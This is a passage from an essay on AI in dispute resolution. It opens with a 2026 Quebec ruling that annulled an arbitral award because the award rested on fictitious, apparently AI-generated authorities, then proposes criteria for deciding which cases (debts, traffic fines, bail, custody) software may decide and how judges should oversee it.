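In a Canadian case, an arbitrator used AI without the parties' agreement. A company that runs a care home in Montreal had claimed about 1.2 million dollars from the public health service for places it kept available without pay for 23 months. In August 2025 the arbitrator rejected the claim because the company's side had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute. His analysis relied on an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which could be found.

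The Quebec Superior Court set the arbitral award aside on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. The health service argued that the court needed expert evidence before it could find that the arbitrator had used AI. Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed. Every authority behind the arbitrator's own reasoning was fictitious, and Sheehan found this enough to conclude, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority. About three months later in Johannesburg, Opperman made no such finding in a case where the judgment contained one invented case among real ones.

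Sheehan argued that an arbitrator must write the decision himself because the parties chose him, deliberations are confidential, and the public has to trust the process. Another of Sheehan's reasons was that decision-makers often discover a first impression was wrong when they write out their reasoning. Assistants and AI tools may still help, as long as the arbitrator stays responsible for the reasoning. Sheehan added that an award might survive if the AI's part was small or concerned a minor point.

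The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award because a party could reasonably believe that checking the cases would have made the arbitrator reconsider. The judge did not find that the company should have won, and Quebec courts can't overturn an award for an error of law. A new arbitrator may well reject the claim again, since the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice clause in a building contract.

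The order covers only this award. Arbitrators' decisions under the same agreement go into a register, so someone could check the citations in the other decisions, but the court did not require that. A trigger like the one in the debt example would have made such checks routine.

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without something as glaring as an invented case. Better software will make detection harder. A tool that checks its own citations would remove the evidence that Sheehan relied on, even if arbitrators read the drafts less carefully than before. Errors planted in the drafts would still show whether arbitrators were reading them carefully.

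The American design avoids part of the problem because both sides know that an AI writes the first draft. Milo argues that parties to an arbitration can agree to give AI a larger role if they are properly informed. The Quebec court did not have to decide whether they can. But if the parties agreed to a draft that a human reviews, their consent doesn't cover a human signing it without review.

### Rules for deciding who gets a judge

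Courts could use four rules to choose which cases software may decide, based on how much is at stake, whether the court can undo a mistake, how much discretion the decision needs and whether anyone can measure if it was correct. Consent can't settle the question because people in court have usually not agreed to be there.

Whether a decision can be reversed is a better guide for sorting cases than the amount at stake, because it takes account of what happens after a mistake. A court can refund money, though only if somebody notices the error. Sorting by amount is simple, but 200 euros may be a week's food for one debtor and little to another. Discretion also matters, because the law sometimes leaves the decision to a judge's sense of what is fair. Spain applies a version of this distinction by letting programs act alone only where the law needs no interpretation.

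System-level supervision depends most on being able to measure correctness, because supervisors can't control an error rate they have no way to estimate. If three judges on a panel regularly disagree about the right answer, auditors can measure how often the software differs from judges, but not how often it is wrong.

Ghanem uses similar tests for letting AI act alone in software security, and adds the useful test of whether an opponent will try to exploit the system. A lender that files thousands of claims can learn which wording the system accepts, whereas a debtor deals with the court once.

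The rules work better applied in order than added up as points. If a mistake would do lasting harm or the decision needs much discretion, a judge should decide before anything takes effect. If neither is true but nobody can measure the error rate, a judge should still decide. Otherwise the court can automate the decision, as long as it audits the results and makes it easy to reach a judge. Consent can widen the court's options only in disputes that affect nobody except the people who agree.

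| | Can the court undo a mistake? | Discretion | Can auditors measure errors? | Is consent possible? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed debt | Mostly, by refund | Little | Yes, if they ask for the evidence | Silence is not consent | Automated order, review on request, audit sample, trigger |
| Traffic fine | Yes for money, less so for a lost licence | Little, unless there is an excuse | Yes, from camera and vehicle records | Yes, if the driver can easily refuse | Automated fixed fine; a judge for disputes and driving bans |
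| Bail | No, for time in jail | Much | Partly, for released defendants | Hardly, from a cell | A judge decides; supervisors test whether a score helps |
| Child custody | Rarely | Very much | Hardly | Parents can't consent for the child | A judge decides; supervisors test any tool that handles the file |

Once a debtor objects, the debt is no longer undisputed and the case should go to a judge. The hard cases are those in which the debtor disputes the debt but does not object. If many debtors have successfully objected to a lender's claims, a court could have a human review that lender's later claims before issuing any order. The court would then be using the results of individual challenges to decide which claims need prior approval.

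In a speeding case, a person may need to consider why the driver was speeding, for example if they were taking a bleeding child to hospital. The form for a traffic fine should therefore have a space for an explanation, and anything written there should send the case to a person. England's unused power to convict people automatically for minor offences would also give defendants a choice, since they would have to opt in. That safeguard is weak if pleading guilty online takes two minutes and seeing a magistrate takes a day off work.

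In bail decisions, wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone are different kinds of mistake. Software that could release people but never detain them would spare low-risk defendants a night in jail, and a judge would still see everyone else. But a release can also do harm that no court can undo, for example to a partner whom the defendant has threatened. Such a scheme would have to exclude violent charges at the very least, and a court should try it only where a trial has shown that the score separates low-risk from high-risk defendants well, which the score in Dane County apparently didn't do.

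Custody fails almost every test. A child who spends a year with the wrong parent can't get the year back, and often no later event shows which parent was the right one. Quebec law bars arbitration of family matters, so parents there could not choose a private AI arbitrator for custody even if both wanted one. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that judging must remain a human responsibility under new court guidelines. Software may still summarise a custody file, and an omission there could do as much damage as a bad recommendation. Supervisors should test such a summary by removing an important page, such as a social worker's warning, and seeing whether the judge notices.

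### Machines for small claims, judges for everyone else?

These rules would mostly send large or complicated cases to judges, and small debts and fines to software. Poorer people are likely to be over-represented in the cases sent to software. Satterthwaite rejects this kind of division. Even if the software made fewer mistakes than judges, poor people could take the division to mean that their disputes don't deserve anyone's attention.

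The usual reply is that many of these people get no effective hearing now. Most debt defendants in Los Angeles never respond, and without software their cases get only a four-minute look at the lender's papers. A program that checked every claim for missing documents, with regular audits and an easy way to object, could protect them better.

The reply is reasonable, but it compares software with a neglected system and could become a reason to keep neglecting that system. A legislature that accepts automated orders because few debtors respond has less reason to ask why they don't. Some never receive the papers, and others can't take a day off work. The court could use part of the time it saves to find out why people don't respond, for instance by telephoning a sample of them.

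A rule for sorting cases is easier to defend if it treats every undisputed debt alike, whether the debtor is a cleaner or a company, than if it lets people pay to reach a judge. Laqueur and Copus suggest that courts could charge more for an appeal when their model sees little sign of an error, so that confident litigants could still override it. But the model is least reliable for unusual cases, such as a debtor confused with someone of the same name, and the fee would then be highest for a person who is right and can't afford it. A free first review would avoid this, and the court could limit the cost by keeping that review short and giving a full hearing only to people who raise a real dispute.

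The builders who use the American AI arbitrator have little reason to feel like second-class litigants, because either side could have insisted on an ordinary arbitrator. A debtor would be in a similar position if objecting were free, took one signature and brought the case before a judge within weeks. If the wait were a year and interest built up in the meantime, many debtors would accept the machine's order whether or not it was right.
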